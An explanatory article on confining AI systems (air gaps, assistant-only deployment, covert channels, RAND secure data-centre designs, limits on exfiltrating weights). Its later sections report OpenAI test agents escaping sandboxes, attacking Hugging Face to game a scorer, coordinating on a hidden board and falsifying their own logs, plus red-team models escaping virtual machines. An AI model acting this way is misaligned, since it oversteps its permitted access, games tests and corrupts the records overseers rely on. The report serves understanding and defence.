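# Air gaps, assistant-only AI and the line between a tool and an agent

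## What do air-gapping and assistant-only deployment restrict?

In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it now trains its most capable models without access to the live internet, after agents it was testing broke into another company's systems in July. The announcement gave practical weight to a decades-old debate among AI safety researchers about how much safety a developer gains by limiting what an AI system can reach or do when nobody can be sure what it will try.

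An air gap physically separates a computer system from every outside network. Assistant-only deployment leaves network access unchanged but limits how people use the system, so that its outputs affect the world only through a person who reads them and decides what to do. Both are forms of confinement, meaning any arrangement that limits what a system can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. A system that stays off the internet only because its developer instructed it to is not confined, since the developer cannot count on it to obey. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI's own standard, a boundary that holds "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it".

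A system can be offline without an air gap. Under logical isolation, software settings separate equipment that remains physically connected. OpenAI appears to use this approach for training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of sandboxes (software enclosures that restrict what a program may touch), virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside real ones) and network perimeters around the whole cluster. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company also kept some connections after July for metrics, logging and authentication. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who told Fortune that a true air gap would require research teams at data centres around the world and questioned whether the extra security would justify the cost.

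The ideas are much older than ChatGPT. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to run another person's program on private data and be sure that it passes none of the data on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, focused on the guard instead of the program. From 2002 he played a text-chat game in which he acted as an AI locked in a box and another person, the gatekeeper, could let it out. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore count five such games by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin. Both men persuaded the gatekeeper to let them out in many of their games, but not all. The evidence is thin, since Yudkowsky never released his transcripts and his gatekeepers had approached him, but it suggests that the person reading an AI's output can also be a point of failure. In 2011 and 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder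 of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that developers could build AI as a "tool", which works out and displays options without carrying them out. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a similar idea, an AI system called an oracle that acts on the world only by answering questions.

### How a text generator comes to act

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file, send an email or look anything up. For that, a developer wraps it in a scaffold: ordinary program code that feeds the model its inputs, runs its requests and returns the results. Each such request is a tool call, a piece of text in which the model names a program and supplies the input for it. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, illustrates the exchange with a question about the weather in Paris:

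1. The application sends the model the question, together with a list of available tools. One of them is a weather lookup that takes a place name.
2. The model responds with a tool call, which consists of the name of the lookup and the word "Paris".
3. The application runs the lookup.
4. The application sends the model the exchange so far, now with the result: 25 degrees.
5. The model writes an answer for the user, or it issues another tool call and the application goes back to step 3.

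Nothing happens outside the conversation until step 3, when the developer's code acts on the model's output. Without that code, a model can write "refund this customer" and no money moves. OpenAI also provides a setting that makes the model behave as though the list of tools were empty. The guide's examples of tools include fetching the weather, reading a customer's account details and issuing a refund for a lost order. In every case, the model outputs a name and perhaps a few inputs, and the code the developer has connected to that output determines whether the result is a harmless lookup or a payment.

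An agent is this same loop left to run on its own. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the scaffold adds each tool call and the model's reasoning to the original prompt and passes everything back to the model, until the model signals that it is done and produces a message for the user (InfoQ, 2026). One turn could contain hundreds of tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. No person needs to look at anything between the user's request and the final message unless the developer has added a pause for approval.

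People who build these systems do not fully agree on which ones to call agents. Simon Willison, a programmer who gathered 211 definitions from the public, settled on one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and the goal gives the loop a stopping point. Willison also collected a looser definition from OpenAI's press material for a developer event: a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the word for systems in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. If a programmer has fixed the path in code, Anthropic calls the system a workflow.

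These definitions treat the weather chatbot differently. It passes Willison's test because it runs a tool in a loop to achieve a goal, but it hardly does "work" for anyone in OpenAI's sense. Under Anthropic's distinction, the answer depends on whether the model or the code decides to make the lookup. For assistant-only deployment, the test is whether anything changes in the world before a person has read the output. A weather lookup changes almost nothing, but it does send a request outside the system, and that request can carry information.

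### Reach, role and motivation

It helps to keep apart three things that a developer might restrict.

- Reach: which networks and machines the system has a connection to.
- Role: whether the system's outputs are advice to a person, or whether software carries them out.
- Motivation: whether the system pursues outcomes at all.

An air gap restricts which outside systems an AI can reach, and assistant-only deployment restricts the role it is given. Neither changes the AI's motivation, so a system with bad aims would still have them under either restriction.

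Developers limit a model's reach rather than rely on its motivation alone, mostly because nobody knows how to check motivation. An engineer can inspect a cable, and can read the scaffold's code to see which tool calls it will run. Motivation, if a model has any, comes out of training, and no comparable inspection exists for it. In November 2026, OpenAI explained that it relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, that is, on the model's pursuing what its developers and users intend. As the model gains broader access in deployment, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on other controls around the system. Tight limits on reach are for the period when the developer knows the model least, but customers mostly want a model that can reach other systems.

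Alignment is also a weaker requirement than the one in the list above, because an aligned system may pursue outcomes vigorously as long as they are the right ones. Some researchers want a system that pursues no outcomes, which would make it safe for a different reason. Whether such a system could still be useful is a separate dispute.

Reach and role vary independently, so there are four combinations, and all of them exist.

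| | Assistant: a person reads the output and decides | Agent: software carries out the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Connected** | ChatGPT answering a question in its chat window | OpenAI's Dots, which browse the web and use apps for people |
| **Isolated** | The GPT-4 service for US intelligence agencies that Microsoft announced in 2024, on a cloud with no internet connection | OpenAI's frontier models in training, which browse and run code inside a stored copy of the web |

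An isolated system can still be an agent, which people tend to overlook because "offline" sounds like "inert". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's models in training have browsers, computer-use tools and environments for running code, which they use on indexed and cached web pages. OpenAI's public statement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, describes this "offline world" as a place where models can still learn to browse, search and use applications. The model picks an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the result comes back to the model. Isolation changes what the model's actions affect, but the system is no less an agent, and the training is meant to make it a better one.

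ChatGPT in its chat window is the reverse case. Anyone with an internet connection can send it a question, so its reach is about as wide as possible, at least for incoming questions. But its answers are text on a screen and have no effect until a person acts on them. This holds only while the product stays in that mode. In July 2025 OpenAI added ChatGPT agent, and as Willison describes it, a user who switched it on let the system launch a real web browser and interact with pages directly. Switching it on moved the product from the left-hand column to the right. The role therefore depends on how a system is deployed, and is hard to tell from the name of the product or model.

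Reach can be just as hard to pin down, because parts of the same system can have different access. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a standard setup in which the commands that Codex runs on a user's computer may edit the current project's files but may not use the network. The model that chooses those commands runs on OpenAI's servers, however, and the scaffold on the user's computer sends it requests over the internet. The system as a whole is therefore connected, even though the commands are isolated. Anyone who describes an AI system as "cut off" should specify which part is cut off and what it cannot reach.

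A sandboxed agent can still affect the system outside its sandbox, even without a network connection. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that tampers with software installed in the project folder. If the user's editor later runs that software, it runs outside the sandbox. The user has then put the agent's change into effect without reading it, so human review has failed as well as isolation.

### Four dangers

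Proposals for air-gapping or assistant-only deployment are often vague about which dangers the restrictions are supposed to prevent. This matters because a measure that works well against one danger may be useless against another.

The main danger discussed in the AI safety literature is that a misaligned system, one that pursues outcomes its developers and users do not intend, will act on its own. OpenAI gives this as its reason for training offline. EdexLive reports that the company considers internet access useful for teaching a model to browse, but says it also gives a capable, misaligned agent ways to affect systems outside OpenAI's control. Isolation limits what such an agent can damage. Assistant-only deployment means a person reads the output before anyone acts on it, which helps to the extent that the reader understands the output and can resist being persuaded by it.

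Someone might also steal the model. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files has the model without its developer's safeguards. Isolation is an appealing defense. The Decoder lists six security measures that OpenAI has proposed for AI infrastructure, and one is that AI systems should be able to operate offline, isolated from untrusted networks. But OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* also explains that the weights seldom stay offline because nearly all of their usefulness to society comes from online use. They have to be on servers that customers can reach, and hackers can attack those same servers. Assistant-only deployment does nothing to prevent theft, because the stolen files are the same whether the model was giving advice or issuing refunds.

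Business Standard mentions the fear of misuse, in which malicious people could use AI to create bioweapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Assistant-only deployment relies on the reader as the safeguard, but here the reader is the attacker and will willingly carry out good instructions by hand. It does limit the speed and scale of misuse somewhat, since a person must do what software would have done. An air gap reduces misuse mainly by limiting how many people can reach the system, though those with access can still ask it whatever they like.

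The last problem is leakage, in which information that the system can read reaches someone who should not have it. Lampson described much the same problem in 1973. By default, Codex can read files across much of the user's machine, because ordinary programming tools need them. Some of those files may contain API keys, the secret codes that give software access to paid or private services. OpenAI therefore turns network access off, which blocks direct uploads of whatever a command has read but also blocks legitimate downloads that a programmer may need. Removing the tools altogether would not prevent all leaks, because a chatbot with one customer's records in its input can still print them in a reply to another customer.

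## What can an air gap guarantee, and against whom?

An air gap leaves no network path between an AI system and the outside world, whatever the system or an attacker intends. How much protection this gives depends on where the attacker starts. A hacker in another country has to find a way in, but a misaligned model is already on the machines inside the gap. The people who ask it questions every day also carry its answers out.

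### What separation does to each danger

Physical separation helps most against theft of the weights. The research institute RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software around a model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 percent chance. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report that argues neither existing data centres nor the AI companies could keep such a state from taking the weights. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* gives a similarly pessimistic assessment of the centres now under construction. If a model is behind an air gap, a remote attacker who has found a flaw or stolen a password still has no way to connect to it.

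An employee who can walk up to the machines doesn't need a network connection to attack them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists sophisticated insiders alongside hostile states among the threats to AI data centres. Guarding against insiders takes different measures. In 2024 OpenAI listed some that it expected AI data centres in general to need, including a ban on carrying data-bearing devices in or out and a requirement that two people be present for sensitive work.

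An air gap protects less against a misaligned system. Even if nobody has noticed the misalignment, the system could not break into another company over the internet, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But it would share its side of the gap with other machines, possibly including the ones that record what it does. People would also still act on its answers, and it might be able to persuade them of things.

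An air gap affects misuse only by limiting who can attempt it, and it similarly limits who can receive leaked secrets. Secrets that the model has read cannot leave over a network, but they can still reach a colleague inside without clearance if the system stores what one user typed and repeats it to another.

### What still has to cross

Nobody builds a data centre in order to leave it sealed. A system that does useful work needs at least four kinds of traffic across the gap:

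- Inputs: the questions and documents that people want the model to work on, any of which could contain hostile code or instructions.
- Outputs: the answers, which are the reason for running the system.
- Updates: new weights, corrected software and replacement hardware, each of which someone outside has made.
- Staff: the people who repair and run the machines, and who go home in the evening.

Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, reached computers with no internet connection, probably on removable drives. Researchers have also shown that an isolated computer can leak small amounts of data through emissions such as heat, sound and radio waves.

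Staff are the hardest route across an air gap to close, because they carry knowledge as well as objects. A company may want to protect its ideas about how to build and train models, which staff can remember even though they can't memorize the weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues conclude that keeping such ideas from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

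Information can also leave through a program's permitted connections. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) distinguishes three kinds of channel through which a confined program could pass a customer's data to the program's owner. Storage channels are files or other memory that the program can write and an outsider can later read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce. In Lampson's example, the owner must receive a copy of the bill, so the program could encode a few bits of the customer's data in the amount charged. Covert channels are side effects not meant to carry information, such as how heavily the program loads the computer, which other programs on the same machine can observe.

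Lampson then gave a rule that would stop every leak: a confined program may not call any other program. He called it "quite impractical", because even a routine request to the operating system can leak. He replaced it with weaker rules. A confined program may call programs that the customer trusts, and the customer must be able to determine in advance what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer calculates the bill from a published price list, so the program cannot influence it. For covert channels, the operating system may have to slow the program down or create meaningless activity to hide the real pattern. Lampson expected this to be inefficient. Lipner wrote in a 1975 reply, quoted in lecture slides from Portland State University (2007), that closing the covert channel "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

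Two of Lampson's remarks apply directly to AI. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, which is a reason to build simple ones. He also pointed out that a customer who can tolerate some leakage can take the easier option of limiting its rate.

### RAND's design for a secure data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) applies much the same thinking to a whole building. The design covers inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers, but not training. It aims for the highest of the five security levels that RAND set out in 2024, where the attacker is a state with the most advanced capabilities. RAND said then that some of the measures needed against such states were not yet feasible, but it now says that a secure inference data centre could be built today with proven technologies. The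 design has four main components.

Partitioning divides the facility into compartments, so that an intruder who takes over one does not automatically control the others. For example, if the machines that receive users' questions are in a different compartment from those that hold the weights, an attacker who uses a malicious document to take over a receiving machine still has to get through a boundary to reach the weights.

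Data diodes are hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. An attacker may be able to trick or reconfigure an ordinary firewall, which is software that filters traffic, but a diode has no return path to open. A service that takes questions and gives answers needs traffic in both directions, so it needs at least two one-way paths. Each diode guarantees the direction of data on its path, but not that the data is safe.

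Formally verified protocols cover part of that gap. These protocols are rules for messages between compartments, with a mathematical proof that they meet a written specification. If the specification allows only messages of a certain form and length, the proof rules out all others, including kinds that no tester thought of. The proof cannot show that the specification is right or that a well-formed answer is true. RAND reserves these methods for the components that need the highest assurance and keeps features minimal and purpose-built throughout, which also reduces how much has to be proved.

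A facility with fixed software does not regularly take in new programs and patches, which closes most of the route that updates provide across the air gap. However, operators have to keep running whatever they installed, including any flaws discovered later.

Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young described a very similar set of choices a few months earlier in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They began with the steps that an AI data centre performs and cut every step and feature it could do without. The resulting design has custom equipment, no networking, restricted physical inputs and as few people on site as possible. The service would be intermittent, and users would have to tolerate delays. Comer and Young also told security practitioners that the usual approach, adding controls to a general-purpose system, has "limited upside".

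RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for most purposes, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A programming agent that has to download current software packages would be close to useless under these restrictions. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets a more modest standard for everyone else. A company could put its 262 controls against organised crime and insiders in place within six to twelve months.

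RAND's design is meant to protect a model from a state that wants to steal, manipulate or misuse it. Much of the design would also hold back a misaligned model, since a diode works the same way regardless of what is sending the data. But the model's answers must still go out to users.

### "Air gap" as a loose term

In its May 2024 statement on infrastructure, OpenAI called "airgap" "an underspecified term" that plays down the compromises involved when a system is inherently connected, as AI services are. Some valuable secrets can stay offline permanently, and OpenAI gives the examples of "cold wallets" that hold cryptocurrency and the root certificate authorities used to verify websites' identities. Their owners rarely need to use them, while an AI company needs its model's weights for every answer it sells.

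OpenAI called its proposal for offline operation "flexible network isolation". It reasoned that someone has to manage the computers and needs access to do so, so it makes sense to design the management network as carefully as everything else. It conceded that this would not suit every use, such as internet-facing tools.

OpenAI was right that the term is vague, but the looser goal allows for logical isolation, which gives a weaker guarantee than physical separation. When software settings keep two connected machines apart, a bug or a careless change can restore the connection without anyone touching a cable. This risk is acceptable against many attackers. It is harder to accept when the system inside is itself good at finding software flaws, and the containment failures of 2026 made that more than a theoretical worry.

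Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 service for US intelligence agencies shows how loosely people use the term "air gap". William Chappell, a chief technology officer at Microsoft, described the service to Bloomberg News in May 2024. The report, carried by the Bangkok Post, calls it "air-gapped", yet about 10,000 people could in theory use it over a network that only the US government can access. The gap separates that entire network from the outside, and people on the network use the model like any other online service.

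Microsoft built this gap for secrecy. Spy agencies wanted to use a language model on top-secret material without the material leaking out or hackers getting in. The model is also static, so it can read files but does not learn from them. Chappell explained that the agencies would not want it to learn from one person's questions and then reveal them. His account does not address a model that might act against its users. When the service went live, it still needed testing and accreditation by the intelligence community. By August 2026, RAND was recommending that the parties concerned start designing in detail and prototyping a much stricter kind of facility for national security work.

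### How much can leave through the answers?

Lampson's easier option, limiting the rate of leakage, suits model weights well because they are so large. Security researchers call this egress limiting. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

Take an imaginary model of 10¹² parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), with each parameter stored in 8 bits. The file is 8 × 10¹² bits long, or one terabyte. Suppose the model is behind an air gap and serves 10,000 users, about as many as Microsoft's service could have, and that each of them receives 2,000 tokens of text a day. A token is a word or a piece of a word. If the model picks each token from a vocabulary of 131,072, which is 2¹⁷, then one token can carry at most 17 bits of information. The most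 that can leave in a day is therefore

10,000 × 2,000 × 17 = 3.4 × 10⁸ bits,

and copying the whole model through its answers would take

(8 × 10¹²) ÷ (3.4 × 10⁸) ≈ 23,500 days, or about 64 years.

No encoding can get around this ceiling. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) relies on a theorem that a message hidden in a model's output can carry no more information than the output's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability. The 64-year estimate is also a best case for the thief, because it assumes that every answer consists entirely of smuggled data and that one person collects all 10,000 users' answers. Real prose has far less entropy than 17 bits a token, so a defender who compresses the text before it leaves could set a much lower limit on outgoing data without inconveniencing anyone.

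Other assumptions favour the defender. A thief might settle for a compressed copy. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a small open model to about 1.15 bits per parameter with little loss of accuracy. At that rate, the theft would take about nine years instead of 64. The number of users matters even more. With 100 million users instead of 10,000, a terabyte of text could leave in under three days, so a cap on total output protects a small closed service but does very little for a popular one. If the model also produced pictures and sound, data could leave even faster.

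An operator can enforce the cap with a slow enough network cable instead of trusting software, because a hacker can't remotely raise the cable's maximum bandwidth. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out that this maximum limits how much data can get out even if someone has violated the security protocols.

The calculation is about copying the weights, which a competitor may not need. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a more capable one. The new model is usually much weaker than the original, according to earlier research reviewed by Brown and colleagues, but distillation needs only ordinary answers from the original. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill models. A closed service with vetted users is better protected against this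 than a public one, because a competitor cannot simply open an account.

Harmful advice needs very little bandwidth. The 2,000 tokens that one user receives in a day amount to at most 34,000 bits, or about four kilobytes, which is enough for a flaw in a piece of code or a wrong recommendation to a general. The limit that protects the weights for decades lets all of this through on the first day. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a stricter arrangement in which the most capable models would communicate only by answering questions from a weaker "gateway" model, within a strict limit on bits, and the gateway would write the full text. This leaves a dangerous model very little room to explain or persuade, but a single bit is enough to give a wrong answer to "Is it safe to launch?" Past a certain point, limiting the amount of output no longer helps, and the operator has to judge what the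 outputs mean.

### Is containment impossible in principle?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no procedure can make that judgement reliably. Their argument goes as follows.

1. A superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result. R is general enough to imitate any other program.
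2. To contain the machine is to stop it whenever its action would harm people and to let it act otherwise. This takes a test that can look at any R and D, always finishes, and always says correctly whether harm will follow.
3. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program T and every input I, whether T will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem.
4. Now write a program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful. This program causes harm if and only if T stops.
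5. A perfect test for harm, applied to the program in step 4, would therefore solve the halting problem. Since nothing can solve it, there is no perfect test for harm, and containment as step 2 defines it is impossible.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses Goldbach's conjecture to illustrate the difficulty. The conjecture holds that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. A program could check these even numbers one by one and open a safe only if it finds an exception. Anyone who certified that this program will never open the safe would have proved the conjecture.

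The proof is sound, but step 2 sets a demanding standard for containment, which must allow every harmless action as well as stop every harmful one. An air gap blocks all network traffic, harmless or not, without predicting anything, so the theorem does not apply to it. Alfonseca and colleagues object to complete isolation for a different reason, that it would forfeit the enormous benefits of a superintelligence. Their theorem matters when someone wants to let good outputs across the gap and needs a way to recognise them.

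Even there, the theorem rules out only a test that works for all programs. Someone may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe. For example, a beginner can show that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never open a safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues build their reply on this point in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They accept that no one can verify an arbitrary AI, and propose building systems from parts whose properties are already proven. One of their designs attaches a judge to a model that is certain to finish its computation. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default instead, so every output it returns satisfies the judge, whatever the model is like inside.

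Melo and colleagues also identify two difficulties. First, somebody has to write the judge, and a program that recognises harmful advice is already most of what the designer wanted. Second, the guarantee can fail when a developer runs the model in a loop, as agents do. Each pass finishes, but the loop may not, and the judge has only assessed single outputs. They propose a counter that forces the system to stop after a fixed number of steps.

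Alfonseca and colleagues considered proofs about restricted classes of programs, which engineers already use for jobs such as train scheduling. They dismissed this approach for superintelligence because people would want to use such a machine on epidemics, poverty and climate change, which do not fit within the restrictions. This more worrying part of their case is a claim about what people will demand of AI, and it no longer depends on the halting problem. A neural network with a fixed input size is decidable in theory, since one could test every possible input, but a 300-bit input already has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody has a practical way to prove that a frontier model's advice is harmless.

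Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper watching a program will eventually catch any violation of a simple prohibition, such as never opening the safe, but cannot clear every safe program, however long it watches. With a time limit, it can always determine whether a program will break the rule within that time, though for some programs an always-correct checker must spend nearly the whole limit running them. These hard cases were rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, and they mostly arise when somebody constructs a program to defeat the checker. The result is therefore much more reassuring for ordinary software than for code that a capable model writes to get past the gatekeeper.

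His gatekeeper does better when it doesn't have to classify every program. It can admit only the programs on a checkable list, which includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, and reject the rest, even if some are harmless. RAND's designers make a similar trade. They leave the model unproven and apply their proofs to the protocols around it, which they can keep simple enough to verify. Those proofs can show which messages are able to leave the building, but the recipient still has to decide whether to believe them.

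## Have isolated AI systems stayed isolated in practice?

In July 2026, and again in September, OpenAI's agents escaped isolation that the company had meant to maintain. Both times, the machines were still connected to the internet, and only software settings or services kept the agents isolated. These incidents therefore provide considerable evidence about logical isolation but almost none about physical air gaps, which neither system had.

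### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with serious hacking, to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from a research model it never intended to release.

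Each agent worked in its own sandbox and was supposed to have no access to the internet or to the other agents. But agents sometimes need to install software packages, and OpenAI did not want them contacting public sites to do so. It instead ran an internal service called Artifactory, which was connected to the internet and fetched packages for them. The agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory that let them send other requests through it. They also used it to leave notes for one another.

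OpenAI's technical report says that between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems. They took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, although Modal says the platform itself was not breached. By 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

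Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by "an autonomous AI agent", but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had accessed OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Its staff connected the alert to the attack the next day, and the company disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

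It could have found out much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and the technical report dates them:

- 8 May: During a training run, an agent has a spreadsheet task that depends on online files it cannot reach. It tries to get to the internet through Artifactory and fails.
- 26 May: Other agents succeed. Around this time an internal team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet.
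- 27 June: A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and find the message board, but the on-call staff advise that the run does not need to stop.
- 4 July: The agents' activity overloads Artifactory and it goes down. Responders then discover that the agents have had administrator control of it.
- 7 July: OpenAI has blocked the routes it knows about, and testing resumes.
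- 8 July: Agents are on the internet again, by a different route.

The leaders who dealt with the July outage either did not know about the message board or did not understand what it meant. Rebuilding Artifactory wiped the board as a side effect, but the agents soon made another.

### What outside investigators found

OpenAI let three researchers examine the agents' behaviour on its premises for a total of six days. Two came from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The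 great majority of agents never took part, but within hours of one agent setting up the main board, more than 50 others had found it and started posting.

The investigators and OpenAI describe the motive a little differently. OpenAI stresses that the agents were trying to cheat by looking up solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they broke into another company mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw could not be used to break in. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags anyway. They believed from reading the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, but OpenAI's version had no such check.

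Some of the agents recognized that they were going too far. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but continued towards its goal. Another hesitated until a different agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as permission. Others read the board, decided that the activity was unethical and left. The task told every agent what its target was, and that instruction did restrain some of them, but a few hundred others ignored it, which makes an instruction a poor substitute for a barrier.

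Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. This is a problem for any kind of isolation, because developers rely on those records to find out what happened inside. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September OpenAI recommended that developers store transcripts where nobody can later alter them. Such storage protects a transcript only after it is saved, so it would not help if an agent had already falsified the entry.

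Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report discloses any removals that were important to their conclusions. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's own report. The accounts of the missed warnings in May and June, and of the later intrusion into OpenAI's network, therefore come mostly from the company, which had little reason to invent them.

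### Incidents at other companies

Developers other than OpenAI have had such incidents. Anthropic has reported that Claude carried out a series of unintended actions on outside organisations, including some US government websites. The White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to the news agency IANS. Engadget also mentions reports of misbehaviour by Google's AI. Neither article describes how the developers had intended to isolate their systems, so these incidents are weak evidence for comparing kinds of boundary.

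### The training run of 20 September

OpenAI tightened its logical isolation after July. In an August update, it required stronger sandboxes for any work that runs model-written code. It also described new network controls meant to ensure that a single compromised program or service would not be enough to reach the internet.

Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* recounts, from OpenAI's report, how an internal research model got around its isolation on 20 September, during a training run that was supposed to have no internet access. The model's task was to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and the search tool OpenAI had provided found nothing useful. The model then discovered that a misconfigured service for looking up internet addresses was passing requests to the outside, and used it to put questions to a public chatbot. The boundary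 was again logical rather than physical, but the access the model gained was trivial compared with that in July.

OpenAI's monitoring did much better this time. It flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then added two independent layers of restrictions to the service, abandoned training of that model, and kept its frontier training paused until 1 October.

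OpenAI has also replayed the recorded activity from July with its newer monitors running. Business Today reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. But an incident is easier to detect once it has been studied, and OpenAI says it used hindsight during its investigation to improve the monitors' recall of this kind of behaviour. The September alert is better evidence because nobody knew in advance what the agent would do. It also showed that an early alert is less useful if the shutdown that should follow it fails.

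### OpenAI's offline world

The arrangement OpenAI announced on 23 October covers frontier training and most evaluations. OpenAI defines which resources each agent may use and builds the surrounding systems so that the agent cannot reach anything else, including the live internet and any other agent it is not permitted to contact.

Instead of the internet, the agents get the "offline world" of stored web pages, which also has an internal search index and a message board, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet*. A mistake or an attack there should affect only OpenAI's copies. Even after July, OpenAI wants models that can cooperate on a task, and an authorised message board lets them do so where the company can see it.

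Several layers enforce the boundary. Besides the sandboxes, virtual machines and network perimeters, Diario TI lists identity controls, traffic filters and systems that halt a run when they detect dangerous activity. An agent that escapes its sandbox should still be inside a virtual machine, and if it escapes that too, it should still be on a network with no route out.

Some external connections remain, however, because researchers need to run their experiments and see the results. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now. After July, OpenAI cut the number of services with outside connections, then tested its defences by having agents attack the remaining ones. The agents found "vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services", Business Standard quotes the company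 as saying, and the flaws gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI says it has since patched the software and tightened the network restrictions.

The testers were teams of OpenAI's most capable hacking models, including GPT-6 Astra Cyber. OpenAI gave them isolated copies of its infrastructure, with source code and configuration details, and set them goals such as reaching an outside server or passing a secret between two tasks that were supposed to be separate. The models used hundreds of billions of tokens. Besides the flaws in the connected services, they found ways to escape from the virtual machines by combining several bugs. They also communicated through side effects on a processor that their tasks shared, a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. This required neither a network connection nor a shared file.

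Some of the bugs were in widely used software. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, so the exercise probably made other people's systems safer too. OpenAI also added monitoring for covert communication between agents.

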